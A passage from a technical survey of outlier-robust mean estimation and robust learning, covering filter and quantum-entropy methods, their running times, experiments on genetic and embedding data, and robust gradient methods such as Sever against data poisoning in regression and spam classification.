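Later filters work for ε up to one half, but their errors grow faster than necessary as ε approaches it. For inliers with bounded variance, the best possible error due to corruption is of order σ√ε/√(1 − 2ε). A filter by Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt has error of order σ√ε/(1 − 2ε), and one by Hopkins, Li and Zhang has error of order σ√ε/(1 − 2ε)^(3/2). At ε = 0.49, these three expressions are about 5σ, 35σ and 250σ.

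Chen, Sridharan and Steurer (2024), in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares*, showed that an existing semidefinite program achieves the best of the three, in polynomial time and with about d·log d points. The program looks for a well-behaved data set that matches the corrupted one on a 1 − ε fraction of the points. At ε = 0.49, that set and the clean sample are guaranteed to share only 2% of their points. Earlier proofs bounded the error using the 98% on which the two may differ, while the new proof uses the shared 2%. If both sets have variance at most σ² in every direction, the average of the shared points is within 7σ of each set's mean, so the two means are at most 14σ apart.

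For Gaussian data, their error for ε near one half is of order σ√log(1/(1 − 2ε)), or about 2σ at ε = 0.49. Peng and Neykov confirmed in October 2026, with minimax rates, that no estimator can achieve a smaller order. But the number of points the program needs grows as d to a power of order log(1/(1 − 2ε)), which is 3.9 here, ignoring constants. The program's running time is the number of points raised to another power of that order, so the exponent of d is about 15, again ignoring constants. By Peng and Neykov's rates, about 50d points are enough to bring the sampling error down to σ. Their estimator runs a tournament among candidate means arranged in a tree, and they don't claim that it is fast.

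Some fast methods also don't need the corrupted fraction ε as an input. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions: An Outlier Fraction Agnostic and Efficient Algorithm* (2021) formulates the problem as finding the smallest set of points whose removal brings the variance under a known bound. A relaxed version of this problem gives an error of optimal order for ε up to 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29.

### Adversaries with less freedom

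The error floors exist because an adversary who can give the outliers any distribution can make two different means produce the same data. If the outliers must follow some structure, more data can sometimes reduce the error to zero.

In mean-shift contamination, each outlier comes from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the inliers, but the adversary chooses that Gaussian's centre. Every data point is then a centre plus Gaussian noise, and a fraction 1 − ε of the centres are at μ. With unlimited data, a statistician could remove the effect of the noise and find μ as the location of most of the centres.

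Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination*, gave the first fast algorithm that does this in high dimensions. It works for ε up to 0.49 and doesn't need to know ε:

1. Find a rough estimate of μ and move the origin there.
2. Give each point a weight that falls exponentially with its squared length, and compute a corrected second-moment matrix. Points whose centres are far away then contribute almost nothing.
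3. Keep only the directions with large eigenvalues. They contain nearly all of what remains of μ, and there are far fewer than d of them.
4. Repeat until about 1/η² dimensions are left, where η is the desired error, and search those exhaustively.

The error goes to zero as the number of points grows, but too slowly to see in practice. Reaching error η takes about d/η² + 2^O(1/η²) points, and no method can avoid the exponential term, even in one dimension. At ε = 0.1, an adversary who can place outliers freely can force an error of at least 0.14. In this setting, getting below 0.14 would take about 10^15 points if the constant in the exponent were 1.

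So many points are needed because Gaussian noise is smooth. Statisticians remove noise by taking a Fourier transform and dividing by the noise's strength at each frequency. Locating μ to within 0.2 requires frequencies up to about 5. At that frequency, Gaussian noise has a strength of 0.0000037, and the sampling error must be smaller than that, which takes about 70 billion points. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak, has a strength of 0.074 at the same frequency, so about 180 points are enough.

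Kalavasis, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms*, built fast algorithms on this principle. One estimates a mean with vanishing error even when a constant fraction of the data are outliers, provided the adversary chooses the outliers without seeing the noise. Their results for mixtures require noise that keeps its strength at high frequencies, which rules out Gaussians. They also prove that methods based on moments need a super-polynomial number of samples for some of the mixtures that their algorithm learns quickly, so a lower bound for moment methods does not always rule out a fast algorithm.

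Another restriction, realizable contamination, allows the adversary only to make data go missing. The chance that a point goes missing may depend on its value but can't exceed ε. For example, people with depression are more likely to hand in incomplete questionnaires. At any value, the density of the remaining data is at least 1 − ε times the original density. Far enough out in the tails, the densities of two Gaussians with different means differ by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ε), so with enough data we can determine the true mean from the tails, even when ε is above one half.

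The error falls very slowly as the sample grows. *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026) gives the best possible rate as σ/√log(n/d) when ε is a constant. Going from 100 points per dimension to 10,000 lowers this rate from 0.47σ to 0.33σ.

Here a fast statistical query algorithm needs far more data than a slow method. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026), in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination*, used the hidden-direction construction again. Write K for (log(1/(1 − ε))/η)², where η is the desired error. Without limits on running time, about d/(η²(1 − ε)) + e^K points are enough, up to constants, including in the exponent. A fast statistical query algorithm needs about d^K points, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent, and the paper gives an algorithm that nearly matches this. For ε = 0.5 and η = 0.2, K is about 12. In 10,000 dimensions,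 leaving out the constants, fewer than a million points are enough without limits on running time, while the fast algorithm needs about 10^48.

Linear regression behaves similarly when the adversary can alter the responses but not the inputs. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) shows that, to reach error σδ, a fast statistical query algorithm needs a number of samples that grows as the dimension to a power of order ε²/δ². Polynomial-time methods of this kind therefore cannot improve on an error of order σε, which median regression already achieves.

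### Does it help the adversary to see the sample?

Blanc and Valiant proved, separately for each kind of corruption, that seeing the sample gives an adversary little advantage if the statistician can draw a larger sample and work on a random part of it. Being able to delete points matters more. An adversary that only adds points, whether or not it sees the sample first, is easier for a fast algorithm to handle than one that replaces points without seeing it.

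Blanc and Valiant also conclude that keeping a data set secret gives little extra protection against corruption. A statistician who doesn't know which adversary to expect should try subsampling, because it works against all of them.

Testing whether a Gaussian's mean is zero or at least some fixed distance from zero can require the extra data. With clean data, the test takes about √d points, or 100 in 10,000 dimensions. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that if the corrupted fraction is even a hundredth of that distance, any test needs on the order of d points, or 10,000, whatever its running time. Canonne and colleagues showed in 2023 that for some versions of this problem, n points are enough against an adversary who adds outliers without seeing the data, but about n^(4/3) are needed against one who sees the data first. With n = 1,000, that is 10,000 points.

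If the data can take infinitely many values, the equivalence between adversaries that see the samples and those that don't can fail completely. A 2025 paper constructs a class of distributions that a learner can identify from finitely many samples if the adversary adds points without seeing the samples, but not if the adversary sees them first.

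## How fast are these estimators, and how well do they work on data?

Averaging n points in d dimensions takes about nd steps, or ten billion in the running example of a million points in 10,000 dimensions. One round of filtering takes only a little longer, because a computer can find the top eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying the data by a vector. But an adversary who spreads the outliers over many directions can force about d rounds, for a worst case of order nd², or 10¹⁴ steps. The filter for bounded variance may remove only one point per round, so its worst case is of order n²d, or 10¹⁶ steps.

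### Guessing the mean and moving the guess

Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge (2018), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time*, reduced the running time to nd, up to logarithmic factors and a power of 1/ε. They used semidefinite programs, which had until then been slower than the alternatives. The convex program of 2016 depended on the variance around the unknown mean μ, and it handled this with the ellipsoid algorithm, which is slow. The 2018 method fixes a guess ν for the mean and finds the weights that minimize the largest variance around ν. This problem is convex because ν is fixed.

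The best achievable value also shows how good the guess is. Suppose the inliers are sub-Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and ν is at distance r from μ. The inliers then have an average squared distance of about 1 + r² from ν along the line to μ, and no reweighting can lower that by much. Once r is above a constant multiple of √(ε log(1/ε)), the value of the program lies between 1 + 0.9r² and 1 + 1.1r². The algorithm uses this as follows:

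1. Take the coordinate-wise median as the first guess ν.
2. Solve the program for ν. If the value is at most 1 plus order ε log(1/ε), return the weighted average of the data.
3. Otherwise, take the program's dual solution, which proves that no weighting does much better. It spreads a total weight of 1 over a set of directions, and at least three quarters of that weight falls on a single direction. This direction lies within about 35 degrees of the line through ν and μ.
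4. Move ν along that direction by the estimated distance r. The direction could point towards μ or away from it, so try both and keep the point with the lower value. Return to step 2.

Each move reduces the distance to μ by at least a quarter. In the running example the starting guess, the median, is 14 away from μ, so about 12 moves bring ν within 0.5, ignoring constants. The average returned in step 2 has error of order ε√log(1/ε), or 0.15, while the last guess may still be about 0.48 away.

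These programs can be rewritten as packing and covering programs, and solvers find approximate solutions to these in nearly linear time. The solutions may slightly exceed the limits on the weights, but the proof allows for this.

The power of 1/ε in the running time affects which estimator is faster in practice. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) gives the best earlier running time as the smaller of nd/ε⁶ and nd², up to logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.1, 1/ε⁶ is a million, so, ignoring constants, the method of moving a guess is faster than the filter only above a million dimensions.

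### Scoring points in many directions at once

Dong, Hopkins and Li removed the power of 1/ε altogether. Their algorithm keeps the filter's loop and changes the scores. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the current data and m its average, the score of a point x is

(x − m)ᵀ U (x − m), where U = exp(αΣ) / tr(exp(αΣ)).

U has the same eigenvectors as Σ and gives each one a weight that grows exponentially with the variance along it. Dividing by the trace makes the weights sum to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the point's squared distances from m along the eigenvectors. With α = 0 all directions count equally, and points are ranked by distance from m, as in pruning. When α is very large, only the top eigenvector counts, as in the ordinary filter. For values in between, every direction with unusually high variance contributes. The method is named after quantum entropy, which measures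 how evenly U spreads its weight over the directions.

Suppose the adversary splits the 100,000 outliers into 100 groups of 1,000 and places each group 100 away from μ, in directions perpendicular to one another. Each group raises the variance along its direction to about 11. A score based on one group's direction would identify only that group. With α = 4, the value in the published code, U puts about a hundredth of its weight on each of the 100 directions. Every outlier then scores about 100 and a typical inlier about 1, so a single round can remove all the groups.

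Computing U directly would take about d³ steps. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) describes an implementation that approximates the exponential by a polynomial and uses random projections to estimate the scores.

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The last column uses a million points, 10,000 dimensions and ε = 0.1.

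| Method | Running time | Steps in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, sub-Gaussian inliers | nd² | 10¹⁴ |
| Filter, bounded variance | n²d | 10¹⁶ |
| Moving a guess | nd/ε⁶ | 10¹⁶ |
| Quantum entropy scores | nd | 10¹⁰ |

*The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, November 2026) still ranked quantum entropy scoring as the fastest method of its kind. Dong and colleagues also used the scores without an estimator, to rank points by how likely they were to be outliers, and often did better than earlier outlier detectors on synthetic and real data.

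### Following the slope

A simpler approach is to run gradient descent on the top eigenvalue of the weighted covariance, as a function of the weights. The derivative with respect to a point's weight is the point's filter score, up to a constant shared by all points, so each step lowers the weights of high-scoring points. The algorithm then adjusts the weights so that they again add up to 1 and none exceeds 1/((1 − ε)n). Unlike in a filter, a point can regain weight it lost earlier.

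The function is not convex, so a descent method could stop at a point far from the minimum. In 2020 Cheng, Diakonikolas, Ge and Soltanolkotabi proved that any point where the gradient is nearly zero still gives an accurate estimate of the mean. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt then showed that such points are also close to the minimum if ε is below 1/3, but can be arbitrarily far from it otherwise.

Oliveira and colleagues explain this threshold by comparing the function with a convex one that nobody can compute, because it measures variance around the true mean. Suppose the current weighted average is a distance D from the average under the best weights. Ignoring sampling error:

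- The hidden function is at least D²(1 − ε)/ε above its minimum, because a small share of the weight can shift the average only by adding a lot of variance.
- The slope that the algorithm can compute is slightly wrong, because it comes from variance around a moving average. This costs at most about 2D².

The method may discard a share ε of the weight, where ε must be slightly larger than the corrupted share. The steps make progress when (1 − ε)/ε is above 2, which means ε < 1/3. This ratio is 9 at ε = 0.1 but only 1.5 at ε = 0.4.

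The paper analyses four update rules based on mirror descent and multiplicative weights, each of which needs one top eigenvector per step. For three of them, the proven error from stopping early falls as T^(−1/4) after T steps, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. The fourth measures the size of a step by how far it moves the weighted average. Its error falls as T^(−1/2), but each step also requires solving a quadratic program over all n weights. None of the four requires knowing how heavy the inliers' tails are, whereas a filter's stopping threshold depends on that. They reach the best possible error if the covariance is known or the variance is the same in every direction. Otherwise, the usual term of order σ√ε remains.

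In simulations with 500 points in 5 and 10 dimensions, Oliveira and colleagues replaced a share ε of the points with copies of a single point at distance 3 from the mean. All four methods came close to the average of the clean points for ε up to 0.3 and broke down between 0.3 and 0.4. At 0.45 and above, the methods found weights that gave a covariance with a smaller top eigenvalue than that of the clean data, but the weighted average was far off. This can happen because a method allowed to discard 45% of the data can discard clean points and keep all the copies, which have no variance. These are very small problems, and most of the simulations used a step-size schedule that the theory does not cover. With the step sizes from the theory, three of the four methods were still far from converged after 1,000 steps.

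Bateni, Minasyan and Dalalyan (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Robust Estimator of the Mean Vector*, modified the dimension-halving method of Lai and colleagues to give it a breakdown point of 1/2 rather than 1/3. At each level, their version discards points far from the geometric median, then keeps a share 1/e (about 37%) of the directions instead of half. This share minimises their error bound, although halving would raise it by only about 6%. The method needs only an upper bound on ε and takes about d³ + nd² steps. The bound on its squared error has an extra factor of log d, which Bateni and colleagues believe comes from the proof. In their experiments, the method took about as long to compute as the geometric median and was far more accurate.

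### The 2017 experiments

In 2017, Diakonikolas and colleagues ran what were, to their knowledge, the first experiments comparing robust estimators in high dimensions, using a laptop. In the main test, 90% of the points were Gaussian with mean 1 in every coordinate and variance 1 in every direction, and the other 10% were outliers (ε = 0.1). The dimension d ran from 100 to 400, with 10d/ε² points, or 1,000 per dimension. Half of the outliers had coordinates of 0 or 1 at random. The other half were zero everywhere except in the first two coordinates, where they could be as far out as 12 and −2. The outliers shifted the plain average by about 0.8 at d = 100 and 1.5 at d = 400, while the sampling error was about 0.03.

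Experiments compared the filter with the plain average, pruning, the geometric median, dimension halving, and RANSAC, which fits many small random subsets and keeps the best fit. The errors of the plain average, pruning, the geometric median, and RANSAC grew with the dimension. Dimension halving did far better, and the filter's error was almost identical to that of averaging only the clean points.

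This was the tuned filter, since the untuned version often removed nothing. It received the true value of ε, which someone with real data would not know.

The covariance test was smaller because the algorithms work with products of pairs of coordinates and ran out of memory. It used 5% outliers, 10 to 100 dimensions and 200 points per dimension. In one version, the inliers had variance 1 in every direction and every outlier sat exactly at the mean, where it lowers the variance. Such outliers are easy to recognise in high dimensions. At d = 100, a clean point's squared distance from the mean is about 100, with a standard deviation of about 14, so a point at distance zero is seven standard deviations out. In the other version, the inliers had much more variance in one direction than in the rest, and the outliers had a similar spike in a different direction. In high dimensions, the filter's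 error exceeded that of the clean data by about 0.0001 in both versions, while dimension halving's error exceeded it by between 0.1 and 2.

### The map of Europe

The 2017 paper also used real data from a 2008 study in which John Novembre and colleagues analysed the genes of 1,387 Europeans. When they projected the data onto its two directions of largest variance, the result resembled a map of Europe. Diakonikolas and colleagues took a 20-dimensional version of this data, rotated it at random, added artificial outliers and tried to recover the map.

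Pruning, RANSAC and several methods for robust principal component analysis failed to recover the map. Two of the principal component methods were semidefinite programs so slow that they had to run on a small subsample. The filter recovered the map, and dimension halving produced a somewhat more skewed one. Diakonikolas and colleagues judged the maps by eye because there is no correct answer to compare them with.

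The filter removed most of the artificial points, but it also removed some real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The data included only four people from Turkey. Diakonikolas and colleagues considered these removals reasonable, because any robust algorithm would treat four such people as outliers in a mostly Western European sample.

Losing four people in 1,387 hardly affects an estimate of the mean, but in a map of Europe, the small groups at the edges are part of the result. The guarantees allow the filter to discard on the order of εn inliers, with no restriction on which ones, so it can remove every member of a genuine group smaller than that without violating any theorem. The filter relies only on the fact that a few points lie far out in some direction, so it can't distinguish a planted cluster from an under-sampled population.

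Anderson and Phillips tested inliers drawn from three equally common Gaussians with different means. Several of the best methods did much worse as the corrupted fraction grew, possibly because they discarded one of the three groups as outliers.

### Too few points for the theory

The theoretical guarantees require about d/ε² points, but many real data sets have fewer points than dimensions. Anderson and Phillips tested this case. Their standard setting was 500 points in 500 dimensions with 10% corruption, for which d/ε² is 50,000.

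The published versions of the filter and of quantum entropy scoring failed badly. Both remove points until the top eigenvalue of the sample covariance falls below 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), which is 1.69 at ε = 0.1. But the top eigenvalue of clean Gaussian data is about (1 + √(d/n))², or 4 when n = d, so the algorithms keep deleting genuine points until very few are left. By this formula, clean data in 500 dimensions falls below the threshold at ε = 0.1 only with more than about 5,500 points.

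Anderson and Phillips replaced the threshold with

(1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)²,

where the last term is a safety margin and t = 10. This is about 6 for 500 points in 500 dimensions, and it approaches 1 as the number of points grows. The table gives average errors over five runs on a simple corrupted Gaussian. Averaging only the clean points would give errors of about 1.05 with 500 points and 1.67 with 200.

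| Method | Error, 500 points | Error, 200 points | Seconds, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.47 | 2.74 | 0.0002 |
| Filter, published threshold | 13.5 | 17.1 | 0.5 |
| Filter, new threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 | 0.2 |
| Quantum entropy, published threshold | 20.8 | 20.9 | 2.7 |
| Quantum entropy, new threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 | 0.7 |
| Dimension halving | 1.14 | 1.76 | 0.8 |
| Gradient descent on the weights | 1.08 | 1.68 | 82 |
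| Semidefinite program, new threshold | 1.17 | 1.67 | 1,183 |

A random point would be about 22 from the mean, so quantum entropy scoring with the published threshold did little better than picking one point. The plain filter was also faster at this size. In theory, quantum entropy scoring's speed advantage comes from needing far fewer rounds in the worst case.

The same methods did well on other kinds of added outliers, including the noise from the 2017 paper. The classic estimators, such as the geometric median, usually did no better than the plain average. The median of means, which splits the data into ten groups, averages each group, and takes the coordinate-wise median of those averages, was an exception. It did almost as well as the best methods when the corrupted fraction and the dimension were small. No method beat the plain average when the data was uncorrupted or when the adversary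 only deleted the most extreme points along one direction. In most settings with deletion, no method matched the average of the full clean sample.

The results were different for two kinds of non-Gaussian inliers. When the inliers came from a heavy-tailed t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the filter, quantum entropy scoring, gradient descent and dimension halving all had smaller errors than the average of the clean points, which is a poor estimator for such data. When they came from the mixture of three Gaussians, dimension halving had smaller errors than every other method and the average of the clean points, until the corrupted fraction passed about 20%. Quantum entropy scoring had large errors on this mixture at some moderate levels of corruption.

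### Embeddings

Neural networks represent words and images as lists of numbers called embeddings. To test robust estimators on real embeddings, Anderson and Phillips used ChatGPT-4o to generate 400 sentences in which "field" meant farmland and 400 in which it meant an area of study. They extracted the word's embeddings, which had 384 to 768 dimensions, from four language models. The task was to estimate the mean of the farmland embeddings when up to 45% of the data came from the other meaning.

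Embeddings don't have variance 1 in every direction, so the filter and quantum entropy scoring first rescaled the data to have an average variance of 1 per coordinate. Quantum entropy scoring also stopped once it had removed more than twice the expected share of outliers. With these changes, its estimate came close to the average of the clean embeddings on all four models. Without the early stop, it did significantly worse than the plain average.

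The filter did very badly on all four models, with or without the early stop, and even without corruption. Rescaling fixes the average variance, but uncorrupted data can still vary far more than average in some directions, and the filter keeps removing points along them. Dimension halving gave inconsistent results. A simple method based on work by Lee and Valiant, which discards the points farthest from a rough first estimate, was among the best, although it did worse on one model when the corruption was heavy.

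Quantum entropy scoring also came close to the clean average on 2,048-dimensional embeddings of cat images mixed with dog images. On 100 word embeddings in 300 dimensions, with pleasant words mixed with unpleasant ones, it noticeably beat the plain average. The simple pruning method did less well on both, and the filter failed again. The filter still failed on the image embeddings when given more data. Even with many more points than dimensions, only quantum entropy scoring and the median of means clearly beat the plain average.

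### Hand-made outliers

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the outliers in advance, whereas the theorems cover an adversary who sees the data, knows the algorithm and picks the most harmful outliers. The experiments can therefore show that an estimator fails, but not that it survives the worst case. Diakonikolas and colleagues looked for noise that no simple pruning rule could remove. From the small errors they measured, they concluded that the constants in the theory are often small, which holds for the kinds of noise they tried.

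The accuracy of Anderson and Phillips's corrected filter can depend heavily on where the outliers lie. In one of their main tests, the outliers formed a tight cluster √d from the mean, or about 22 in 500 dimensions, which raises the top eigenvalue well above the filter's threshold of 6. But suppose the adversary controls 30% of the 500 points and puts them all at one point about 5 from μ. By a standard approximation for random matrices, the top eigenvalue then stays just under 6, so the filter stops at once and returns the plain average, which the outliers have moved by about 1.5. Sampling error alone, with 350 clean points, would be about 1.2.

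The embedding tests used real data, but the outliers were ordinary embeddings of another meaning or another animal, not points chosen to mislead an estimator. A method that just discards distant points did well on the language-model embeddings, although the adversary assumed in the theory would easily defeat it.

The standard proof for the random filter gives no guarantee at 10% corruption (ε = 0.1), so the evidence that the filter works at that level comes mostly from experiments with noise that was not designed to defeat it.

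## How does a robust mean make learning robust?

Training a model means choosing parameters w, a list of d numbers, that make the average loss over the training data small. The gradient of each data point's loss is how fast that loss changes as each parameter changes. Gradient descent averages these gradients and moves w a short way in the opposite direction. As with any plain average, a single corrupted point can shift this average arbitrarily far.

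A robust estimate can replace the plain average of the gradients at the current w. These gradients serve as the data points, and the mean to estimate is the gradient of f̄, the average loss under the clean distribution. In this section, σ bounds the standard deviation of the clean points' gradients in every direction. The filter for bounded variance estimates the gradient of f̄ to within order σ√ε.

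### From gradient error to parameter error

Suppose f̄ is smallest at w*, and its curvature in every direction is at least m and at most L. Along a direction with curvature c, the gradient is c times the distance from w*, so a step of size η multiplies that distance by 1 − ηc. The best fixed step size is η = 2/(m + L), which shrinks the distance by at least the factor (L − m)/(L + m). An error of at most e in the gradient moves the new point by at most ηe. If D is the distance from w*, the distance after the step is at most

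(L − m)/(L + m) · D + 2e/(m + L).

This bound stops shrinking at D = e/m. With a robust gradient, e is of order σ√ε, so the parameters end up within a distance of order σ√ε/m of w*, a bound that does not contain d. For example, with m = 1, L = 4 and e = 0.3, 15 steps reduce a distance of 100 to at most 0.35.

Mean estimation is a special case. If the loss is half the squared distance from w to the data point, the gradient is w minus the point, and m = L = 1. The first step then moves w to the robust mean of the data.

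The guarantee weakens as the loss becomes less well behaved. If f̄ is convex but may be flat in places, the bound on the excess loss is of order σ√ε·r, where r is the radius of the region searched. If f̄ is not convex, training is guaranteed only to end at a point where the gradient of f̄ has length at most order σ√ε, so no small change to the parameters would reduce the clean loss quickly. Such a point may be a poor local minimum, a saddle point or a plateau.

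### Robust gradients at every step

In *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018) estimated the gradient robustly at each step of gradient descent. They used the dimension-halving method of Lai and colleagues, so the error in the gradient is of order σ√(ε log d). Their proof splits the data into batches and uses a fresh one for each step, because otherwise the parameters w would depend on the data used to estimate the next gradient. Prasad and colleagues expected that a more complex proof could avoid the splitting.

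In simulated regressions with 10% outliers, this method's error stayed near 0.1 as the dimension grew, while the errors of least squares, RANSAC and three other methods increased. Prasad and colleagues also reconstructed photographs of faces partly covered by ten random blocks. They modelled each picture as a combination of 20 standard face images, so every pixel was a data point and the covered pixels were outliers. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.09, compared with 0.21 for least squares and 0.13 for the best competing method. The best possible combination of the 20 images had an error of 0.05. Because the model had only 20 parameters, this test provides little evidence about performance in high dimensions.

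### Sever

Estimating a robust gradient requires a pass over the whole data set, whereas stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, needs only a few points per step. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, also noticed that most runs of the filter during descent removed nothing. Their algorithm, Sever, therefore trains to the end with an ordinary learner, filters once using the gradients at the solution, and then retrains:

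```
Input: training points, an ordinary learner, gradient spread σ

1. Train on the current points to get parameters w.
2. Compute each point's gradient g_i at w, and their average ḡ.
3. Find the direction v along which the gradients vary most.
4. Give each point the score τ_i = (v·(g_i − ḡ))².
5. If the average score is at most c·σ², return w and stop.
6. Draw T uniformly between 0 and the largest score.
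7. Remove every point with τ_i ≥ T and go back to step 1.
```

The published pseudocode compares the sum of the scores with c·σ in step 5, but the proof needs the test shown here. Steps 6 and 7 are the random cutoff of the bounded-variance filter.

Step 5 works for the same reason as the variance test for means. Training makes the average gradient of the current points zero, so if the clean points' gradients average to a vector of length G, the outliers must have shifted the average by G. A shift of that size requires a variance of at least (1 − ε)G²/ε along its direction, which is 9 when ε = 0.1 and G = 1. Sever stops only when the variance is at most cσ², so G is then at most σ√(cε/(1 − ε)), which is of order σ√ε.

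The theorem requires one set of at least (1 − ε)n clean points that satisfies two conditions at every w the learner might choose:

- The gradients of the points in the set have variance at most σ² in every direction.
- Their average is within σ√ε of the gradient of f̄.

With probability at least 9/10, Sever then returns a point where the gradient of f̄ is at most γ + O(σ√ε), where γ is the precision of the ordinary learner. The proof requires at least two thirds of the data to remain after filtering, and the filter may remove up to 11εn points, so the proof works only for ε up to about 3%.

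Using robust gradients at every step needs a weaker assumption than Sever does, because the set of well-behaved clean points may differ from one w to another. Sever needs the same set for every w, since it never restores a point it has removed. But Sever works with any existing training software, including solvers that find the least-squares answer directly.

For linear classification, Sever gives a useful bound when ε is small, but the ellipse theorem of Charikar and colleagues does not. Diakonikolas and colleagues limit the length of w to ε^(−1/4), so the general bound for convex losses is of order ε^(−1/4)·√ε = ε^(1/4). This limit adds at most another ε^(1/4) to the loss, provided few inputs lie close to any flat boundary. At ε = 0.0001 the bound is about 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, while a classifier with w = 0 has a hinge loss (the loss used by support vector machines)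 of 1.

### Drug data and spam

The experiments used a simpler version of Sever that removes a fixed share of the highest-scoring points in each of a fixed number of rounds. This version needs ε but not σ. Diakonikolas and colleagues compared it with six alternatives. One removed nothing, one was RANSAC, and the others removed points with unusual inputs, large losses, large gradients, or gradients far from the average.

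The first task was to predict the activity of chemical compounds from 410 features using ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large parameters. There were 3,084 compounds for training and 1,000 for testing. Diakonikolas and colleagues designed the outliers so that their products of input and response cancelled those of the real data, which pushes the fitted parameters w towards 0. They also tuned the attack so that the outliers' inputs and losses looked ordinary. Most of the alternatives then did worse than removing nothing, because they mainly removed real compounds and left the outliers with more influence.

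The second task was to detect spam in Enron emails, with 4,137 training emails and 5,116 features. The learner was a support vector machine, a linear classifier, and the outliers came from a published data-poisoning algorithm run with 96 settings. The table gives the drug result at 10% outliers and the worst spam result over all the attacks at 1% outliers.

| | Drug data, squared error | Spam, emails misclassified |
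|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 1.23 | 3% |
| Sever | 1.42 | 7.3% |
| Alternatives | 1.51 to 2.33 | 13.4% to 20.5% |

With 3% outliers in the spam data, Sever's worst error rose to 13.5%. Its error was at most 7% on 42 of 48 attacks but much higher on the other six, where the first trained classifier labelled some outliers correctly. A point that a support vector machine classifies correctly by a clear margin has a gradient of zero, so Sever couldn't detect these outliers. After Sever removed others, the retrained classifier misclassified these outliers and their scores rose. Two rounds were too few to remove them, but a third reduced the worst error on those attacks to 7.4%.

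The defender had two advantages in these experiments. Diakonikolas and colleagues tuned the learner's penalty on clean data, which someone facing an attack would not have, and they added the third round after seeing where two rounds had failed. But they also searched for the attack settings that hurt Sever most, which made this a harder test than most of the experiments on mean estimation.

### Linear regression

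In linear regression, the response is y = w*·x + noise, where x is the input and the noise has mean zero, standard deviation s and no dependence on x. The gradient of half the squared error is

x·(x·(w − w*)) − noise·x.

If the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction and w is at distance D from w*, the average gradient is w − w*, which has length D. The largest variance of the gradients in any direction is s² + 2D². This grows with D, so no fixed σ bounds the standard deviation of the gradients for every w.

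Iterating solves this. Suppose s = 1, ε = 0.01, the step size is 1, and the error of the robust gradient is exactly √ε times the gradients' largest standard deviation. A step that starts at distance D from w* then ends at distance √(0.01·(1 + 2D²)). Starting from 100, the distance falls to 14, 2.0, 0.30 and 0.11, then levels off at about 0.10, which is s√ε. Estimating w* in a single step, as the robust mean of y·x, would leave an error of 14.

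The first step can also fail. When D is large, the error is a fixed share of the true gradient, about √(2ε), or 14% at ε = 0.01. Prasad and colleagues proved that above some constant ε, an adversary can make any robust estimate of the gradient zero at the starting point, so descent never moves. In their simulations, the method got stuck there when ε was high enough.

Sever handles the growing spread by running several times, each time on a smaller region around its latest answer. Its theorem for regression gives an error of order √ε when s = 1. The theorem requires inputs with bounded fourth moments in every direction and about d⁵/ε² points, or 10²² in the running example. The drug experiment used far fewer, at 7.5 points per dimension.

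Robust linear regression needs a stronger assumption on the inputs than bounded variance. Suppose there is one input, equal to 1/√ε for a share ε of the points and 0 for the rest. Its average square is 1, but only the nonzero points contain information about the slope, and an adversary who can corrupt a share ε of the data can replace all of them. *Robust Linear Regression* (2020) proves that no estimator can succeed under bounded variance alone, even without noise. A bound on the fourth moment rules out this example, where the fourth moment is 1/ε. *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression* (Klivans, Kothari and Meka, 2018) had shown earlier that some assumption on the inputs is necessary.

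### Inputs that vary more in some directions

The calculation above assumed that the inputs have the same variance in every direction. Real inputs rarely do, and the condition number κ, the largest variance divided by the smallest, measures how unequal the variances are. If the inputs are scaled so that the largest variance is 1, and w is wrong by D along the direction of smallest variance, the true gradient has length only D/κ, but the error of the robust estimate is still of order √ε·D. Descent works only if √ε is well below 1/κ, so ε must be below about 1/κ². At κ = 10 this limit is 1%, ignoring constants.

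*Robust Regression Revisited* (2021) weakened the requirement to ε below about 1/κ. Its algorithm, like Sever, alternates between fitting and filtering. The proof measures error by the quality of the predictions, so a mistake in a direction where the inputs vary little counts for less, and it requires about d²/ε³ points. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) showed that the same algorithm needs only about d/ε⁴ points when the inputs are Gaussian. A third approach estimates the inputs' covariance robustly, rescales them so that κ is about 1, and then runs the regression. *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart, 2018) gave a method of this kind with error of order s·ε·log(1/ε), which doesn't depend on κ, but it needs about d² points.

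The table applies the comparison by Adil and colleagues to d = 10,000, ε = 0.05 and κ = 10, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors in the number of points.

| Method | Points needed | Points in the example | Prediction error | Error in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust gradients at every step | d/ε | 200,000 | s·κ√ε | no guarantee |
| Fitting and filtering, 2021 analysis | d²/ε³ | 8 × 10¹¹ | s√(εκ) | 0.71s |
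| Fitting and filtering, 2026 analysis | d/ε⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁹ | s√(εκ) | 0.71s |
| Unknown covariance, no dependence on κ | d²/ε² | 4 × 10¹⁰ | s·ε·log(1/ε) | 0.15s |

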